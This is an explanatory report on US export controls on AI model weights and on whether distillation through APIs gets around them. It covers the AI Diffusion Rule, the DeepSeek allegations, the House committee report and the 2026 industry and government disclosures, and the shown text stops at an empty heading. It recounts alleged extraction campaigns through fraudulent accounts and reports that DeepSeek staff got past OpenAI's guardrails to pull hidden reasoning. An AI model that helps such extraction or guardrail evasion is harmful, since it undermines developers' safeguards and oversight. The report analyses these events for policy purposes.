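# US export controls on AI model weights and the argument that distillation gets around them

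## January 2025: what the AI Diffusion Rule controlled and what it left out

US export controls on AI model weights require a company to get a government licence before sending the trained core of an advanced AI model abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, adopted the first US control of this kind in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule and removed the weights control in November 2026. A persistent objection to the control is that a rival without access to a model's weights may still be able to query the model and train a competitor on its answers.

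### Weights, access and export licences

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers write the program, but its output is close to gibberish before training. Training runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights file can run, copy and alter the model without its developer's help.

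A model is open-weight if its developer publishes that file, and closed-weight if the developer keeps the file private and sells access to the model instead. Customers usually get this access through an application programming interface (API). They send prompts over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and the customers receive only the answers.

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model (the teacher), stores the replies and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. This process transfers no weights. The student has different weights from the teacher but reproduces some of its abilities.

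US export law works from the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An export moves the item out of the United States, a reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. For some licence applications there is a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A licence exception lets a company proceed without applying for a licence, as long as it meets the exception's conditions.

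### Why control weights as well as chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, with China as the main target. Those restrictions made it harder to train a powerful model but did not cover models that already existed. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS argued that the weights hold most of a model's value. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered. The weights of an advanced model come only from months of training on thousands of advanced chips, so a country short of chips has every reason to try to obtain them.

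Weights are also harder to control than chips. A smuggler has to buy, hide and ship hardware, while a thief can copy a file and send it anywhere at once, and nobody can recall the copy. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights and can then permanently use everything the model can do. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological or chemical weapons, more easily than someone who only has API access.

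The argument for combining the two controls was roughly that an adversary with the architecture and code but no weights has nothing it can use, and could train its own weights only with thousands of advanced chips. Requiring licences for both weights and chips would therefore keep it from getting either. The rule's chip quotas and country tiers matter to the weights control because, without some limit on chips, a country that could not get the weights might have trained an equivalent model. For data-centre operators that it approved country by country, BIS set chip allowances meant to keep them about 12 months, or one model generation, behind the frontier.

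Distillation complicates this argument. The developer of a student model still needs chips, so the chip controls affect distillation too. But the teacher model's answers may reduce the training needed to reach a given level of ability, and BIS did not discuss in the preamble how large that reduction might be.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule created a new list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the parameters of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual arithmetic steps). BIS considered this count a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, since performance tends to rise with training computation when the architecture stays the same. BIS left open the possibility of using a better measure later.

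A technical note to the entry gives the method for counting operations. In a simple densely connected network with N parameters, each item of training data takes 2N operations on the forward pass, when the network computes an output, and 4N on the backward pass, when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. Fine-tuning and other later training also count towards the total.

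The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, and concluded that the control would not affect existing models. BIS deliberately set the threshold above existing models because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. The government's technical experts were worried about the next generation. The threshold assumed that more dangerous models would also take more computation to train. That assumption looked weaker by late 2026, when it emerged that frontier models can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

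For a model above the threshold, the licence requirement applied to every destination in the world. How officials would treat an application depended on where the recipient had its headquarters, or where its ultimate parent company did. The rule listed the United States and 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Recipients from anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. That included companies from friendly countries such as India, Poland and Israel, and moving to a listed country would not have helped them: the London office of an Indian company was still Indian for this purpose. (One passage of the preamble extends the presumption of denial to every application involving these weights. The regulation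 itself confines it to recipients from outside the list.)

Companies from the listed countries mostly did not have to apply for a licence. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive controlled weights at home or almost anywhere else, but not at facilities in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An American cloud company could therefore have stored a controlled model in its own data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive the same model there, which officials would have refused by default.

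The exception came with demanding storage conditions. The facility had to meet the security standards the US government sets for its own high-impact cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. It had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and the operator needed a programme against insider threats. BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 15, 2026 to comply with these security provisions.

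Deemed exports could have caused trouble for American laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed ally. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian developer could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence.

BIS also extended the control to models made outside the United States. If a developer abroad trained a model past the threshold on advanced chips under US export control, BIS treated the weights as a product of American technology, which put them under US jurisdiction. They stayed there even after further training on other hardware. The developer did not always need a licence, because the same exception and review policy applied as for American weights. But the control had a very wide reach on paper, because so much of the world's AI training runs on such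 chips.

A developer can rent chips in an American data centre, train a model there and take the weights away without buying a chip or a model from the provider. BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags", the signs of a possible violation that exporters should look out for. The new flag applied to cloud providers that help train a model above the threshold for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. BIS was particularly concerned about the US subsidiaries of such companies, which might pass the weights to the parent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting an illegal export.

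### What the entry excluded

The rule did not control published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. For example, small companies and independent safety researchers can work with open models in ways that closed ones do not allow. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

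It makes little sense to guard a closed model when an equally good open one is free to download. BIS therefore excluded closed models below a second, movable threshold. This was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A developer could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

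The preamble and the control entry describe this exclusion differently. In the preamble, BIS said it covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which compares ability. The entry instead compares training operations, counted as the number needed with the most efficient published training methods. Suppose a developer released an open model that matched the frontier but had taken only 10^25 operations to train. By the preamble's logic, less capable closed models should then be excluded from control. Under the entry, a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations could stay controlled even if the open model outperformed it, because it had used far more operations than were now needed. BIS did add that the number should not fall as algorithms improve, which protects a developer from losing an exclusion it already has but does not help a closed model that was over the threshold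 to begin with. The exclusion therefore works as the preamble describes only if good open models take many operations to train.

A separate exclusion covered closed models built from an open one, unless the developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training or more than 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10^25.) If a company added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained on 9 × 10^25, the result would exceed the main threshold but still need no licence. If it added 4 × 10^25, the exclusion would no longer apply. The 25 percent figure is ambiguous because the entry refers to the operations "defined in Note 2" and contains two notes with that number. Perkins Coie took it to mean a share of the model's total training, which is the natural reading if the reference is to the technical note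 that defines operations.

### API answers and training data from other models

Answering prompts through an API did not count as exporting weights. The entry covered parameters, defined as values learned during training, and a model's answers are not parameters. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed continued worldwide access to the most advanced models as a benefit of its approach, including access through APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It did not limit that statement to particular countries, so the rule added nothing to whatever sanctions and other limits already applied to API customers in China.

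The security guidelines for approved data centres abroad also did not prohibit API access to AI models, and would do so only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources inside the United States. So BIS had at least considered that access might one day need its own control. In January 2025 it chose to restrict the export of model weights but not access to the models' outputs, because it wanted users around the world to benefit from the models without possessing them.

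One storage condition came closer to addressing copying through an interface. Operators had to review every interface that could reach the weights, determine how much output it needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap the rate there. If the weights could leak out at that rate in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API secured against "model extraction attacks". A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would leak out in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second. A service with many customers could easily exceed that rate, so the requirement to secure the API would have applied to many of the facilities under these conditions.

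BIS did not define model extraction, a term people also use for distillation. The calculation concerns the size of the weights file, which suggests that BIS mainly had in mind theft of the file. A distiller needs far less output than the amount of data in that file, and its prompts can look like ordinary customer traffic. The condition applied to facilities that stored weights under the licence exception and to operators with BIS approval for their data centres. An American developer that kept its weights in the United States and held no such approval did not have to meet it.

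The rule dealt with distillation only in how it counted a model's training operations. The count excluded the work of collecting and curating training data, but a further technical note required some developers to include operations performed for or by a teacher model. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it. Where several closed models supplied the data, only the training of the largest one counted, and no operation counted twice.

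The note could extend the controls to a student model whose own training falls far below the threshold. For example, a student might take 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and use a fifth of them to train on answers from a closed teacher that took 1.2 × 10^26. Under the note, the student's total would be at least 1.23 × 10^26, and its weights would need a licence like the teacher's. The most obvious target was probably a developer that distils its own large model into a small one that is cheaper to run and then wants to export it, but the note applies equally to a competitor that collects the answers through an API.

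The note would have been hard to use against such a competitor. Applying it required knowing how many operations went into training the teacher, and the rule did not oblige a closed developer to publish that figure. Even if the figure were known, the licence requirement covered moving weights, not collecting a model's answers or training a student on them. A Chinese developer could have distilled an American model in China, on controlled American chips, and run the student on its own servers without exporting the student's weights or transferring them to anyone. It could also have put those weights on the internet for anyone to download. They would then have counted as published, and the entry did not control published weights, whatever model had supplied the training data.

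## January to May 2025: DeepSeek, the House report and the decision not to enforce the rule

On January 20, 2025, a week after BIS made the AI Diffusion Rule public, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1. DeepSeek had begun in 2023 as a spinoff of the hedge fund High-Flyer. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, it matched or came close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights. *Silent Saboteurs*, a February 2025 study of US AI policy by Rhodium Group, estimates that DeepSeek charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for API access. A week after the release, the chip designer Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day.

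### The accusation against DeepSeek

On January 28, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it. Some of it came out the next day in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed in the autumn of 2024 that people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek were taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API. The sources thought the group might have broken OpenAI's terms of service or got round limits on how much data a customer could collect. They did not say what the group had done with the data.

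OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. It said in a statement that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, but declined to give details to Nolan for the *Fortune* article *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025). DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions.

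Anyone using DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the company built R1, could also see that its answers often named OpenAI as its maker. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, took this as a strong sign that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. But by then the web contained a great deal of text copied from ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could have picked up the claim without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI. That explanation fits DeepSeek's own statement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text deliberately generated by a model). The statement covers only the first stage of training, though, and a distiller would more likely use a teacher model's answers in the later stages, which turn a base model into something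 like R1.

OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, so ordinary customers could not simply copy the reasoning. Nolan suggested that o1's visible answers, which also go step by step, might have been enough to help train a rival. Nolan added that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, that may explain only part of R1. DeepSeek's published method relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm rewards correct answers. This can work without a teacher model. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS warned policymakers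 against dismissing the company's achievements as theft and propaganda.

### The circumvention argument

The DeepSeek affair suggested an argument against controlling weights at all:

1. The control protects a model's capability by keeping the weights away from certain people.
2. Those people can still get the model's outputs through an API, if necessary under a false name.
3. The outputs are enough to train a comparable model.
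4. So the control is porous, because a rival can get the capability without the weights.

BIS had more or less accepted the first two points in the January rule. The disagreement is about whether a model's outputs are enough to train a comparable model. R1 did not settle that empirical question, because nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much the company had used outputs from OpenAI's models.

Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument against the weights control itself before May 2025. The public debate was mostly about chips. Ball, for example, wrote that chip controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score, partly because distillation was cheap and common. Ball still supported those controls because a country needs large numbers of chips to run a model for millions of users, no matter how it got the model, and Ball thought most of the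 economic and military benefit would come from running models at that scale.

Ball did want to drop the weights control, but for other reasons. *Diffusion Confusion*, Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional the week the rule came out, called removing the control "an easy win" for the incoming administration. The essay objects to the spread of complicated regulation, with no mention of distillation, and predicts that the security conditions for storing weights abroad will gradually become the standard for data centres inside the United States.

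Rhodium Group came closer in February, when it questioned whether the United States could stop rivals from free-riding on its investment in frontier models and gave distillation as one way they might free-ride. But it expected the policy response to be country-based restrictions on API access, which would increase control.

More explicit versions of the argument appeared after BIS had abandoned the rule. In July 2025 the National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* (2025) argued that access to frontier capabilities "no longer depends solely on massive compute or proprietary model weights". But it also called controls on closed weights vital, and proposed a registry to track models and distillation pipelines derived from American research. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) wrote that distillation circumvents the defences American companies have built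 around their weights, by which it meant cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes, not export licences. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied the same reasoning to chip controls, arguing that distillation partly circumvents them. The four-step argument above is therefore largely a reconstruction, and several of the people who supplied its parts wanted tighter controls.

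### A worked example

A rough calculation appears to support the argument that distillation gets around the rule. Suppose a developer downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of a closed model's answers. By the rule's formula, this takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 1/24,000 of the 10^26 threshold. A hundred of the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used, each running at a plausible 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would finish in about 30 hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that CSIS used to price DeepSeek's training, this would cost less than $6,000. The developer could also exempt the trained model's weights from the control by publishing them.

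However, the example leaves out the computation needed to train the base model. If its original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 1,500 times as many as the distillation. The distiller can skip this step only because another developer has already done it and published the weights. Distilling this way therefore depends on good open-weight models as well as on API access, and a rival without a suitable open model would first have to get the chips to train its own. The small number of operations also isn't a measure of how good the student will be, since much of its ability may have been in the base model already.

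Collecting the answers is also harder than training on them. Ten billion tokens is five million answers of 2,000 tokens each. If the closed developer charged $60 per million tokens, they would cost $600,000, about a hundred times the chip bill. All the requests would pass through the developer's systems, so the developer could limit the volume, hide part of the output or close suspicious accounts. A distiller can make this harder by spreading the requests over many accounts, but it still depends on the developer's service.

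Stolen weights, by contrast, give an adversary all of a model's capabilities at once, including ones a distiller might not think to ask about, with no usage limits or monitoring. Just Security points out that the adversary could also study the weights to build competing systems.

The weights would also be useful for distillation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from 2025, distinguishes black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's answers, from white-box distillation, which requires the teacher's weights and trains the student to match the teacher's internal representations as well. An effective export control on weights leaves a rival with only the black-box method. Black-box distillation may still be a serious leak, but a smaller one than losing the weights.

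### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released it together. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers and apparently relying on restricted Nvidia chips. It also called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models.

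In the report's executive summary, the committee called the distillation techniques "unlawful" and accused DeepSeek of "stealing". In the chapter headed "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", it made the weaker charge that DeepSeek had violated American companies' terms of service. It quoted OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models and from extracting data by automated means. Breaching those terms is not necessarily a crime, and the committee did not name a law that the distillation had broken.

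Its evidence came from American AI companies. Industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that the distillation had happened. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels to hide their identities, though it gave no source for these details. The most specific testimony was a letter in which OpenAI made four claims:

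- DeepSeek employees got past guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs.
- R1's reasoning structures and phrasing sometimes resembled those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees used OpenAI models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data.
- DeepSeek probably also used leading open-source models to create synthetic data.

If the claim about guardrails is right, DeepSeek may have obtained some of the reasoning that OpenAI was hiding from customers. But in the passage the committee quoted, OpenAI said that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, and did not quite say that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them. The similar phrasing is weak evidence by itself, because R1 could have picked it up from web pages or open models. Using a model to grade and filter data is also different from training on its answers, although it too can pass on some of the teacher's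 abilities.

The committee did not publish the letter, citing it only as a document on file. It also published no account records and no figures for how many requests DeepSeek made or how many tokens it collected. It did not identify which OpenAI models were involved or estimate how much worse R1 would have been without them. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the matter. Rhodium Group had pointed out in February that developers of closed models were lobbying for wider controls on China while facing cheap Chinese competition. The testimony may still be true, and it fits with what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw. It seems likely that people at DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in ways the terms prohibited, but how much this contributed to R1 is far less clear.

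The episode could not have tested the weights control. Microsoft noticed the suspicious traffic in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before companies had to comply with the rule. The models of the time were also below the rule's threshold, by Perkins Coie's estimate. If the allegations are true, DeepSeek got round OpenAI's terms of use and technical safeguards, but not an export control on weights.

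The two parties announced the report in nearly identical press releases, but the Republican one was more certain about how DeepSeek's model was trained. In the Republican version, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the model "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". In the Democratic version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), it "was likely trained" on such material, which is closer to the committee's finding. By February 2026 Moolenaar was saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on the report, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025).

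The committee concluded that the United States should expand its export controls. It wanted more money for BIS, restrictions on additional chips such as Nvidia's H20, and security standards to protect frontier developers against distillation and theft. It also recommended remote access controls on data centres, computing clusters and models trained with American chips. Taken literally, this would cover access to most of the world's advanced models, including the API access that BIS had left unrestricted in January. The committee also wanted BIS to define dangerous models partly by what they can do, such as help create weapons, and not only by the number of operations used to train them. It did not discuss ECCN 4E091 by name, but it proposed controlling access as well in response to distillation and did not suggest that controls on models had become pointless.

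### The May 2025 announcement

Less than four weeks later, the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS issued *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

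BIS justified its decision by saying that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the previous administration's policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

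The announcement did not give distillation as a reason or mention model weights. Its complaints were mainly ones that industry and foreign governments had been making about the whole rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarised the critics' case that the restrictions were too broad and that foreign competitors would fill the gap left by American companies. The law firm thought BIS had accepted that criticism, at least for the time being. Officials may have privately doubted whether a weights control could work, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the circumvention argument influenced them.

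BIS continued to pursue controls against China. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export law, and it published advice on spotting chip smuggling. It also issued a policy statement on helping Chinese companies train AI models. An American who provides "any support or service" for such training may need a licence, but only if they know the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy might apply to a developer that knowingly sold API answers for such a purpose. It would do little about a distiller who opened accounts under false names, because the developer would not know who the customer was.

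The announcement left the weights control in the regulations, because a press release cannot amend them. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had rescinded the rule. BIS said it would publish a formal rescission and later a replacement, but gave no date for either. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* told clients that the text of the regulations had not changed, but that ECCN 4E091 had "effectively been removed" for compliance purposes. Morrison Foerster was more cautious, noting that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights control and might bring it back in another form.

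An American company that now exported controlled weights without a licence would have been relying on an instruction to enforcement officials that BIS could withdraw at any time. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

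## May 2025 to late 2026: how far distillation can stand in for the weights

The argument that distillation gets around export controls on weights depends on its third step, that a model's answers are enough to train a comparable one. In May 2025 the public evidence on this step was thin and mostly concerned DeepSeek. Two experiments from early 2025 had measured what a student model gains from a teacher model under known conditions. From February 2026, American developers and security agencies published details of what Chinese companies had been collecting, and a fierce dispute began over how much it had helped them.

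### Learning from text alone

After collecting the teacher's answers, a distiller throws out the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests. In training, the student receives a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty, −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 when q is 50 percent and about 3 when q is 5 percent. After billions of such adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

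The teacher's answers do not reveal its weights, because many different sets of weights could produce the same text. The student can therefore have a different size and architecture. It learns how the teacher behaves on prompts like the ones the distiller chose.

An older form of distillation gives the student more information. Before a teacher outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "so" 60 percent, "therefore" 30 percent and "hence" 10 percent. Someone who runs the teacher can train the student to match these probabilities by reducing −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. A customer who receives only text sees the word "so" and would have to repeat the query many times to estimate the probabilities.

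In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) saw no evidence that mass distillers had obtained such probabilities or closed models' full hidden reasoning. The point about reasoning is disputed, because OpenAI had told the House committee that DeepSeek staff extracted reasoning outputs.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four uses of a teacher model: generating synthetic training data, extracting chains of thought, cleaning data, and grading a student model's work. Grading matters because it extends distillation into reinforcement learning, with the teacher judging which of the student's own attempts deserve a reward. A simple program can grade a sum, but grading the conversion of a large codebase into another programming language requires a very capable model.

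### Two experiments from early 2025

DeepSeek ran the clearest published test of learning from a teacher model's outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, including Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

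The distilled version scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison. It solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 47.0 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the scores were 57.2 and 40.2 percent. The difference was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (62.1 against 55.0), and on MATH-500, where both versions scored above 90. R1, the far larger model from which the distilled version was trained, solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, about seven points more.

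That strongly supports the third step of the argument, at least for problems with checkable answers. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its complete reasoning, which developers of closed models hide. A company that can afford to train a larger model also has a better alternative to distillation than reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its much larger V3 base model, the AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with no teacher in that stage of training. Distillation was the cheaper way to get a good small model, but a company with enough chips could use reinforcement learning to get a good large one. DeepSeek's researchers thought going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

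The second experiment measured how the benefit changes with computing power. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They scored each model by its cross-entropy, the average −log q penalty on real text, which is lower for better models. They compared distilled students with models of the same size that learned directly from the text.

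Distillation from an existing teacher gave better results than ordinary training up to a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training caught up, and distillation could not reach a lower cross-entropy when both methods had enough data and computing power. If the developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, it got better results by training the student directly.

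Distillation favours a company that queries a rival's model, because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. If the advantage of distillation is largest when training is limited, it should help most where chips are scarce, and US chip controls try to create that scarcity. But past some point a stronger teacher produced a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in what the two models are able to learn.

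These results probably overstate how well distillation through an API works, because the students trained on the teacher's full probabilities. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, and the experiment covered the first stage of training, whereas companies mostly use API answers in the later stages.

Neither experiment covered long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or code editor over many steps. CNAS suspects that grading a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve has a very different effect from grading one that takes 10 million. A decisive test would require training a Chinese frontier model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the base model and both datasets, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

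### The disclosures of February 2026

In February 2026 three American developers published accusations within days of one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was the most detailed. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, resellers ran many of these accounts and mixed this traffic with ordinary requests.

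Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that 16 million exchanges would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table divides this estimate among the companies in proportion to their exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
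| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 120–325 billion | Agentic coding, coordinating tools |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This produces a chain of thought for training, but it is a reconstruction and may differ from the model's original reasoning. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

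Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not say who was behind it. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. The three companies Anthropic named had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

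Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It published totals and descriptions but no account records. It also competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for export controls, so it had reasons to present the problem as serious. Still, the accusations are specific and three competing developers made similar ones, so large-scale collection likely took place.

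The counts do not measure how much the collected answers improved anyone's model. CNAS compared the total with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that the extracted volume, even split among three companies, would exceed that "by orders of magnitude". But an equal split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times as much, and the split was far from equal. On Lambert's estimate, DeepSeek's own share would be smaller than the R1 dataset.

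Sokhansanj drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. DeepSeek had made by far the fewest queries but built some of China's strongest models, which suggested to Sokhansanj that its distillation might have been no more than ordinary industry practice. But even a small number of queries can matter. DeepSeek got its large gain on AIME from 800,000 samples. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is almost a fifth of that number, and it includes only the activity that Anthropic detected on its own models.

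### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. In a joint advisory, the agencies wrote that the companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from these models since at least late 2024, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

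They also listed which models each company had queried. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, DeepSeek had used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok 4. This weakens Sokhansanj's inference from two months earlier, because Anthropic's count covered only one of the four companies whose models DeepSeek allegedly used. It does not settle the old question about R1. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, half a year after R1, so at least the Grok 4 entry must concern later DeepSeek models. Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

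The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's best-known figure, its reported training cost of $5.6 million. They said it left out the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If the allegation is right, the figure understates what it took to build the model, because the American companies that trained the teacher models bore part of the expense.

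The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### How much distillation contributed

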